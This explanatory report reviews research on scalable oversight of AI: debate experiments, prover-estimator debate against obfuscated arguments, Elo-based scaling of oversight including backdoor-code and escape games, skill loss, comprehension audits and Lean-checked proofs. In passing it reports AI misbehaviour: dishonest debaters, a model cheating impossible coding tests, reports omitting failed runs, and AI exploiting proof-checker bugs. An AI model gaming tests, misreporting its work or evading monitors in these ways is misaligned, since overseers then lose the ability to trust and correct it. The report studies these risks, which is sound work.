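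Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasive skill directly, though with AI judges. They made the advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a lone adviser was. In a debate, the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more than the other side.

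In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, the judge started with the correct answer and a single adviser argued against it. The judge ended up wrong in just over half of them. Debate helped both judges with mainstream views and sceptics, but its advantage over consultancy was large only for the mainstream group (71 against 56 percent) and was statistically uncertain for the sceptics (69 against 64 percent).

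Judges were also better calibrated after debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone with no information who said "50 percent" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

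In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by 16 percentage points but left it only a little above chance. Combining several judges' separate votes after a debate raised accuracy to 62.5 percent, or 65.3 percent when the votes were weighted by confidence. Much of this gain was already present before the debate, since debate added about 19 points with or without the weighting. Letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy.

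Judges were still more often correct when they were more confident. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61 percent of all verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 75 percent of those in which the judge was at least 85 percent confident. Only about a quarter of the verdicts were that confident. A developer could train on only these, but would then have little training data on the questions that people find hardest.

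Replacing the people with weaker AI judges may not solve the problem. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debate worked best where a verified quotation could settle the question. The gains were smaller and less consistent where the debaters' advantage lay in knowledge or reasoning that the judge could not easily check. The questions and judges also differed between the experiments, so the kind of knowledge gap may not fully explain these results.

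### Combining human and AI verdicts

An organisation could also let the AI decide most cases and ask people only about the rest. This is worthwhile if people get some cases right that the AI gets wrong, and if the organisation can identify those cases.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried this on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The tasks included science questions, factual research, reading long texts and recognising deception. More than 420 people without special expertise and the AI model GPT-5-mini answered the questions and stated their confidence. One source was so easy for the AI that the researchers left it out when combining the human and AI answers.

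The researchers used 40 percent of the remaining questions to adjust the confidence ratings to match actual accuracy and to choose a threshold for each type of question. On the other 952 questions, the simplest method kept the AI's answer if its confidence was above the threshold, and otherwise used the answer most people had given. Other versions also used people's confidence.

| | Correct answers |
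|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 68.9% |
| Best combination | 69.3% |
| Perfect choice between the two | 77.8% |

The best combination gained about four correct answers out of 952, which could easily be due to chance. The last row is based on the 8.9 percent of questions that people got right and the AI got wrong. The combination missed nearly all of this possible gain because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

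The combination did better than AI alone on questions that required a web search (88.3 against 86.7 percent) and on graduate-level science questions (69.3 against 68.2 percent). It made no difference on long texts or on a set of very hard expert questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. People did slightly better than the AI on one of these tasks, but the combination did no better than the AI alone.

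Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. The first showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's 37.7 percent. But accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by only 5 points on those it had answered incorrectly, and the smaller gain was statistically uncertain. People were mostly adopting good suggestions rather than correcting bad ones, which is a poor form of oversight.

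In the second kind of help, the AI split each question into smaller ones, and people answered those it was unsure about. This helped with web searches and long texts but failed on all the deception tasks. There, the AI's smaller questions covered the apparent subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and left out whether one of the speakers was being deceptive. This part of the study had only a few questions for each type of task, so the results for each type are rough.

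Experts might catch more of the AI's mistakes than these participants did. But a company that has people review only its AI's low-confidence answers will still miss errors in the high-confidence ones, so it should also have people check a random sample of those.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Critics and debaters can help only if they find the flaw in an answer. A dishonest debater can prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which splits a false claim into many smaller claims so that nobody can tell which is false.

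*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A computer can quickly tell that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime, but finding its factors may take far too long. Suppose a dishonest AI claims that such a number is prime. It divides the possible factors into five ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but not which one, so it picks a range to challenge. The dishonest AI divides that range into five, and so on. Eventually the judge checks a tiny range, finds no factor, and wrongly declares the dishonest AI the winner.

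Buyers of mortgage securities could face a similar problem if they know that the pools must contain bad loans but cannot find them. The problem has also arisen in human experiments at OpenAI in which, according to UK AISI, dishonest debaters won with obfuscated arguments or ambiguous language. A later proposal added cross-examination to address the ambiguity, but more recent human experiments, including one by Michael and colleagues, have not used it.

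Prover-estimator debate removes the need to find the flaw:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely these claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks one claim and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the two continue until a person can judge the remaining claim directly.
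5. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of an error and loses if it was wrong. The amount depends on the size of the error, and later rounds count for more.

Suppose one of five claims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each claim an 80 percent chance of being true but adds that they cannot all be true, so the overall argument fails. The prover now picks a claim and objects that 80 percent is too low. If a person then judged that claim directly, the prover would gain 0.2 if it was true and lose 0.8 if it was false. Its average gain is

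0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The prover cannot gain by hiding a flaw so well that even the prover can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The estimator may need more computing power than the prover. The upper limit on how much more it needs grows more than eightfold with each additional claim in a round, so the prover has to keep the number of claims small.

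An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one that does not fail because of small doubts about its parts. The condition is

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong, and a small ρ means a stable argument. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, and the conclusion depends on the majority. In this case ρ is 4, so if each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20 percent chance of being overturned. For an argument with 20 steps that must all be right, ρ is 20, and the same doubt about each step could be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong.

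The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even correct ones. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but this could rule out much useful work, such as a long calculation in which every step matters. An honest prover must also be able to tell whether its own smaller claims are true, and the final human judgment must be reliable. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability. UK AISI lists testing the protocol with human participants as work still to be done.

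### When the gap between overseer and AI widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the AI becomes stronger than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game and gave both players Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to compare players' strength. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_AI − *E*_overseer) / 400))

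| AI's advantage in rating | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 24% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 1% |

These ratings measure skill at a particular game, which may rise faster or more slowly than general ability. In the researchers' model, skill stays flat until a player has enough general ability to play, then rises linearly with that ability until it reaches a maximum. Oversight therefore gets easier as AI models improve if gains in general ability raise the overseer's skill more than the skill of the AI it oversees.

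The researchers tested four games, with AI models in all the main roles. They also calculated whether oversight would work better in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Suppose the AI is 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability, but overseers have a 400-point advantage in the game over equally able opponents. If both sides' skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, a single stage succeeds half the time. With two stages of 200 points each, the overseer has a 76 percent chance of succeeding in each stage and a 58 percent chance of succeeding in both. With three stages, the overall chance falls slightly, to 56 percent. If overseers have no advantage in the game, a single stage is best, because each extra stage adds another chance to fail.

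At a gap of 400 points in general ability, even the best number of stages usually failed:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

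At this gap, the estimate for debate is much better than the rest but barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random wins half the time. In the Backdoor Code game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. More capable attackers more often managed to write faulty programs that still passed the ordinary tests, but they were no better at hiding the faults.

These percentages cannot be applied directly to people. All the overseers were AI models, the researchers told the other models to behave badly, and the figures for staged oversight were calculated from fitted lines rather than observed. Engels and colleagues also assume that each stage is independent, but a fault that one overseer misses could weaken the next overseer.

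Of the kinds of help researchers have tried with people, debate with verified quotations has the best record when judges know much less than the debaters. Judges who had not read the story did nearly as well as those who had. Nobody has shown that debate works as well when the judge could not follow the debaters' reasoning even with the whole text, and the small gains on scientific topics are a reason to doubt it. Critics have helped people with summaries and code, but the experiments that paired critics with much weaker judges used AI judges and problems with known answers. Showing people GPT-5-mini's most likely answers did little to help them catch its mistakes, so there is little reason to expect this method to work with a much stronger model.

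## AI laboratories whose staff direct research done by AI

Staff at AI laboratories increasingly direct whole research projects that AI agents carry out, whereas a judge in a debate has only one question to settle. The results of these projects shape the next model the laboratory builds.

An AI research project involves choosing an idea, designing an experiment, writing the code, running it and interpreting the results. Researchers who did all this themselves learned how their systems worked along the way. Now a researcher can write a paragraph of instructions, leave AI agents to work for hours and then read a summary. If the agents make a mistake that nobody notices, it can end up in a trained model, and fixing it may mean training the model again.

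### How much of the work AI does

In 2026, AI wrote about 75 percent of new code at Google, 80 percent at OpenAI and more than 80 percent at Anthropic, according to the laboratories' own figures collected in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

These shares don't show who makes the decisions, because a programmer can specify every detail and have AI type the code. Anthropic's estimate of how much research its model Claude "leads" is more informative. AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. The definition does not require that person to understand the result. Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development and was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent.

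OpenAI reports how often its agents succeed at research tasks of different lengths, and how often people have to step in. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these interventions are a poor measure of understanding, since a person may step in after reading the code or only because the result looked wrong. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a threshold in its figures at which it would limit the automation.

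Some staff now read little of the code their agents write. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. The creator of Claude Code expects that Claude will next start most of the agents, that hundreds or thousands of them will run at once, and that people will step in only when something looks unusual.

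### The oversight gap

Oversight need not get worse as AI research increases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Oversight here includes both understanding the research and using that understanding to control it.

Suppose a team makes 100 software changes a week, and each needs half an hour of review. The team needs 50 hours of review and does 40, leaving a gap of 10 hours. AI agents then raise the output to 280 changes, which would need 140 hours of review. If AI tools halve the time each review takes, the need falls to 70 hours. The staff also spend less time writing code, so they might raise their reviewing to 60 hours, keeping the gap at 10 hours. If they instead use the spare time to start more projects and still review for 40 hours, the gap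 grows to 30 hours.

Chan and colleagues give other reasons why the gap could shrink. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that would be unacceptable with people. Better AI may also make fewer mistakes. But a company that needs fewer researchers may have fewer people to do the reviewing.

### Code output and review comments in open-source projects

The laboratories publish little about how their staff review AI's work, so Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. In these repositories, a programmer proposes a change, and others can comment on it before someone adds it to the code. The researchers compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

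Among 337 regular contributors, median output rose from about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183 percent. Review did not keep up:

| Accepted changes | Reviewed by another person, early 2024 | June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 reviewed lines, early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trace of AI use | 77–78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
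| Traces of AI use | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From accounts that submit changes in bulk | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

People were about as likely as before to review an ordinary change, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line, partly because changes got longer. The monthly figures imply that the average reviewed change with no trace of AI grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to 600 in June 2026, while the average number of comments on such a change fell from about 1.5 to 1.1.

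The bulk accounts may be closer to how laboratories will work. These 42 accounts each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, usually with the help of automation. By the second quarter of 2026 they produced 15 percent of accepted changes, and most of those changes received no review from another person.

Fewer comments may not mean less attention. A reviewer can understand a change and have no objections, perhaps because an AI tool has already removed the obvious faults. Line counts also include software-generated files that nobody would normally read. The researchers found traces of AI in 17 percent of the changes submitted in the second quarter of 2026, but many tools leave no trace, so the first row of the table probably includes a lot of AI-written code. The lower review rate for changes with traces of AI also disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular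 contributors.

The study gives some reason to think that reviewers now pay less attention to each line of code. It did not count the faults they missed, so it cannot show how much the share of faults they catch has changed. Laboratories may also review their private code more or less carefully than the code in the study.

### What programmers learn when AI writes the code

More time for review would not help overseers who lack the knowledge to find faults. Bainbridge worried that plant operators who had never run a process by hand would lack this knowledge, and programmers who learn their trade with AI could lack it too.

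In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with a randomised experiment on 52 people who used the programming language Python at least weekly. None had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors, without using AI.

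People who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those who had worked without it, according to InfoQ (2026). The AI group was only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap in scores was largest for finding errors, the skill an overseer needs most. The people without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors.

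The results also varied a lot with how people used the assistant:

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
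| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last group got its code from AI, much as the first did, and took less than five minutes longer. This is encouraging for laboratories that want both speed and understanding. But the groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so those who asked more questions may have been more curious or able people who would have scored well anyway.

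The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much either group remembered later or whether the AI users would have caught up with practice. Although they did not test it, Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, since people who only give an agent a goal have less reason to think about the code.

### Doctors' unaided detection after AI arrived

Experts who already have a skill might also lose it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious spots on the screen but was switched on only some days, so the researchers could compare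 examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years of experience. When working without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before it was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about the same.

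This was an observational study, and other things changed besides the use of AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. New routines could also have affected their work. He doubts that people with decades of experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds the season and differences between patients as possible explanations. It found no other direct evidence that doctors had lost skills after using AI.

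A later trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had AI, while they used it and after they gave it up. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

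| Share of examinations that found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group did clearly better or worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. The trial was too small to rule out a modest change, especially since some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

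Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect might be a habit that fades once doctors stop using AI. An earlier study they cite found that doctors moved their eyes less across the screen when they used such a tool. A temporary effect would still matter in an AI laboratory, where staff use AI every day.

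### Five reasons why errors in AI-run research are hard to catch

Even overseers who keep their skills may miss the errors that AI makes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, explain why this could happen in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. They imagine a laboratory that uses each model to help judge whether the next one is safe. The final product is an estimate of how likely it is that the new model secretly pursues aims of its own. The authors, who work at UK AISI, argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the AI researchers are not trying to deceive anyone. They give five reasons, which the following examples illustrate:

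1. Training on human approval leads to selection for approval. If reviewers never notice when a report leaves out failed runs, for example, training on their verdicts may encourage the omission.
2. AI makes mistakes that people would not expect. An agent that writes a test for secret scheming might call the file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check file names.
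3. Copies of the same model tend to share mistakes. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20 percent chance of being false, it is 20 percent.
4. AI can produce far more research than people can compare. Ten papers form 45 pairs that might share a hidden weakness, while 1,000 papers form almost 500,000.
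5. Some arguments may be beyond human understanding. An AI might judge a model safe because of a pattern it has learned from thousands of other models, but have no way to express that pattern in concepts that people know.

The third reason is that people can underestimate how likely failures are to occur together. Investors made this mistake with mortgage securities, when claims that seemed almost certain to pay failed together. The risk is harder to estimate for the papers, because nobody has a record of past failures from which to work out how strongly their errors are related.

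Scientists can usually correct such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this, since a laboratory that wrongly believes a model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error. This is less of a problem in research on making models more capable, because researchers can quickly measure whether a new method works.

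The paper's argument is mostly theoretical. It acknowledges that many of today's errors, including some serious ones, are fairly easy to catch. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks in spring 2026, for instance, it tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. Nobody has compared how often errors are caught in human and AI research of the same difficulty. The paper suggests an experiment that could help, in which an AI hides errors in a collection of papers and a team with AI assistance looks for them.

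Scalable oversight, including debate, is one possible solution, but existing methods do not show how to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaw. Another is to have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. The developer would score the studies by how well a second AI could predict the original conclusions from them.

### How a comprehension audit works

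Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the research they are responsible for. A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors with the necessary expertise spend time learning how the laboratory works, then follow its projects.
2. They choose a contribution, such as a new training method or a finished experiment. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team whose output rises while its review comments fall.
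3. They study the code, results and records without telling the people responsible.
4. They call a meeting at short notice and question those people for up to about 90 minutes. Participants may use software to find and display their work, but may not use AI to analyse it or to produce answers.
5. They give the contribution a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. For each important aspect, at least one person has to give an adequate answer, but it need not be the same person every time.
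6. If the contribution fails, the laboratory pauses work on it and holds back anything that depends on it, including systems for internal use, until the team demonstrates that it understands the contribution. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything, and the laboratory withdraws the affected releases.

The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. Managers are not allowed to punish anyone for a poor result, because people who fear for their jobs would try to hide what they don't know.

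The required understanding depends on the subject:

| Tier | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The inside of the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

Nobody can fully explain how a large model works, which makes the last tier necessary and also limits what the audits can achieve. A team could pass an audit with an excellent knowledge of its software but little idea of why its model behaves as it does, even though the most serious errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe are mistakes about this.

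In an invented case in the proposal, an audit reveals a flaw in a team's system. The system tries many versions of a model, gives each a combined score and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The auditor asks what happens if a run ends early. The team leader says the system excludes that run, but a colleague opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs. A failed run could therefore get the best score using results for tests it never completed. Nobody in the room knows whether this has happened. The contribution fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every change to the code and the team had explained the overall design well.

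In another invented case, an engineer cannot explain a strange result but knows its possible causes and why the team decided not to investigate. The engineer's reasoning is flawed, but the contribution still passes the audit because the audit tests understanding rather than the quality of the research. A pass therefore does not mean that the conclusions are right.

The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one of them is

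1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of the contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, but if only 5 percent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random audits can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with fairly little work, but they would probably miss a single dangerous gap.

### Metrics and practice without AI

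Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated research and the effects of that automation. Several concern oversight, such as how researchers spend their time, which actions AI may take without approval, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. The most direct is a regular review of defects, in which a company would take a random sample of AI's work and record what kind of review each item had, what faults emerged later, and how long they took to find.

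A company could also ask its staff to work without AI at regular intervals. Bodkin and colleagues cite a related proposal for periodic checks of unaided understanding, which leaves open how a laboratory should carry them out. The three approaches answer different questions:

| | Comprehension audits | Defect reviews | Regular practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do people understand this piece of work? | How many faults get past them? | Can they still do such work themselves? |
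| After a bad result | The work stops | Managers decide | Managers decide |
| Main weakness | Understanding may not lead people to catch faults | Nobody may find the worst faults until much later | People can keep their skills without knowing what the agents did |

Defect reviews come closest to measuring the catch rate, but they miss any fault that stays hidden. Audits can give a warning before anything has gone wrong. They also have a fixed consequence, whereas a company whose defect rate rises from 3 to 5 percent can decide the increase is acceptable. Chan and colleagues recommend reading their metrics together. An increase in both the number of high-stakes decisions AI takes part in and the defects in its work is more worrying than either increase alone.

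The Polish study is a reason to be cautious about relying on practice. After AI was introduced, the doctors worked without it in almost half of their examinations, but their detection rate was lower than before. If AI caused that fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Practice could be more useful for people who are still learning, since those who worked without AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned more.

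Getting people to work without AI can also be hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check recordings of participants' screens.

### Cost, rehearsed answers and the lack of a trial

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about three months for two full-time auditors, and 150 hours of the laboratory's time. This excludes the time needed to introduce the auditors to the laboratory. The work would be a small burden for the laboratory. It may be harder to find auditors who understand the latest research and do not depend on the few companies they would examine. Rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. A laboratory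 that can end an auditor's access also has some power over the verdict.

Teams might also study their project just before the meeting. Short notice leaves little time for this, and follow-up questions can expose a rehearsed answer, as in the example of the unfinished runs. Auditors also look for records showing that the team understood the work when it approved it. But a failure can stop a release, so a team has a reason to bluff even if nobody will be punished. Bluffing is most likely to work on an auditor who cannot follow the explanation and does not want to admit it, like the regulator who approves a bank's complicated argument.

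If teams study more because they might be audited, that is partly a success. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The benefit would be smaller if teams studied only what auditors usually ask about.

No laboratory has tried comprehension audits yet. Regulators similarly test nuclear plant operators' knowledge, but engineers understand a reactor much better than anyone understands a large AI model. The proposed trial would test whether auditors can keep to their schedule and agree on at least 90 percent of their ratings. It could not show whether the audits make research safer. If almost every team passed, the staff might understand their work well, or the questions might be too easy. A laboratory could find out by combining audits with defect reviews and checking whether contributions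 that passed had fewer faults later.

### When testing the outcome is enough

A more basic objection is that people don't need to understand every part of something if they can test whether it works. Programmers have long trusted compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions, without reading the output. Chan and colleagues cite programming languages as an example of how automation can let people control more complex systems. If an agent makes a training program run twice as fast with the same results, a laboratory can measure that and may gain little from having someone explain every line.

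This works only if the test covers what matters. People trust compilers after decades of use in which errors usually came to light, but a new research agent may behave differently from the previous one. In the invented case of the automatic scoring system, the test itself was faulty, so the team needed to understand how the system produced the scores before it could trust them.

Safety research is harder still, because a laboratory cannot test a model in a situation where it could do catastrophic harm. It has to use safer tests and judge how well they predict the model's behaviour in the real situation. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want people to keep understanding and approving AI research until there is strong evidence that AI can check it safely on its own. When there are few auditors, it makes sense for them to start with the code that runs safety tests and the experiments behind decisions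 to release a model.

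## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, people can sometimes safely accept a result that nobody fully understands. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was far too long for anyone to read, but experts certified it as correct within a day.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. According to the hypothesis, all of these points except some well-understood ones lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

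Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, along with a four-page note. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the code fills 175,187 files and has no comments. Reading its 17 million lines at one every two seconds, eight hours a day and five days a week, would take about four and a half years. A version in ordinary prose, drafted with Claude, was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

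### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a very short theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The statement before the `:=` sign is that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* for any natural numbers *a* and *b*. The proof after the sign just cites a theorem from Lean's library here. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from the rules of logic and establishes exactly this statement. If somebody changed the statement to `a + b = b + b`, the kernel would reject the proof.

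The kernel checks each step of a long proof in the same way and rejects the proof if any step fails. People who trust the result are therefore relying on the kernel, the statement and the axioms, which are assumptions that a proof may use without proving them. Lean has three standard axioms, and it can list every axiom a theorem depends on. The list would show if an author had added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "proved" it in one line.

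A computer can confirm that there is no fault anywhere in a formal proof, which is a kind of assurance an overseer usually cannot get. A formal proof has to contain all the evidence for its conclusion, whereas buyers of mortgage securities might have had no feasible way to find hidden bad loans.

Until recently, most proofs took too much work to write in this much detail. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had needed months to verify the original 129-page proof from 1995.

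### What a person still has to read

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* if *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives this attempt to state it:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers (ℕ) include zero. If *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, both sides of the equation are zero, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it. A person has to notice that the condition "greater than zero" is missing.

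People had already read the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems that Lean's users have built over years. The statement is short: if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is not 1 or one of the known exceptions (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of *s* is 1/2. A reader also has to check the definition of the zeta function, but this takes the same effort whether the proof has ten lines or 17 million.

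How much a person has to read depends on how many definitions the statement needs. In October 2026, the company Axiom released a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its AI agents wrote the proof in 24 days.

| | Lines of proof code | What people have to check |
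|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, original proof | 17 million | A short statement using Mathlib's definitions |
| Riemann hypothesis, shortened proof | 76,000 | The same statement |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines with the relevant definitions |
| Hodge conjecture, statement only | None | A statement that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib |

A longer proof adds computational complexity, which a computer can handle. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but succeeded once Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. People still have to deal with the problem complexity that comes from more definitions.

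Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions in Axiom's statement. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the definitions are right. If the definition of one group on the list were wrong, for example, the list would probably be incomplete and the theorem false, so Axiom's agents could not have proved it. But the proof's existence would not reveal a mistake that left the theorem true but weaker than intended.

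### How people checked the Riemann proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four criteria that Buzzard had published eight days before the proof came out:

| Question | Who or what answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts who had vetted Mathlib's statement |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people, who all got the same exported proof |
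| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs that compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent ones |

Only the first question required mathematical judgment. The statement was also in Mathlib before the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose an easier one. The kernels checked an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original files contained something malicious.

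Using several kernels protects against a mistake in one of them. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a series of bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI became very good at looking for them. Selection for approval could make such bugs dangerous. If a developer keeps whatever the kernel accepts, an AI might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked.

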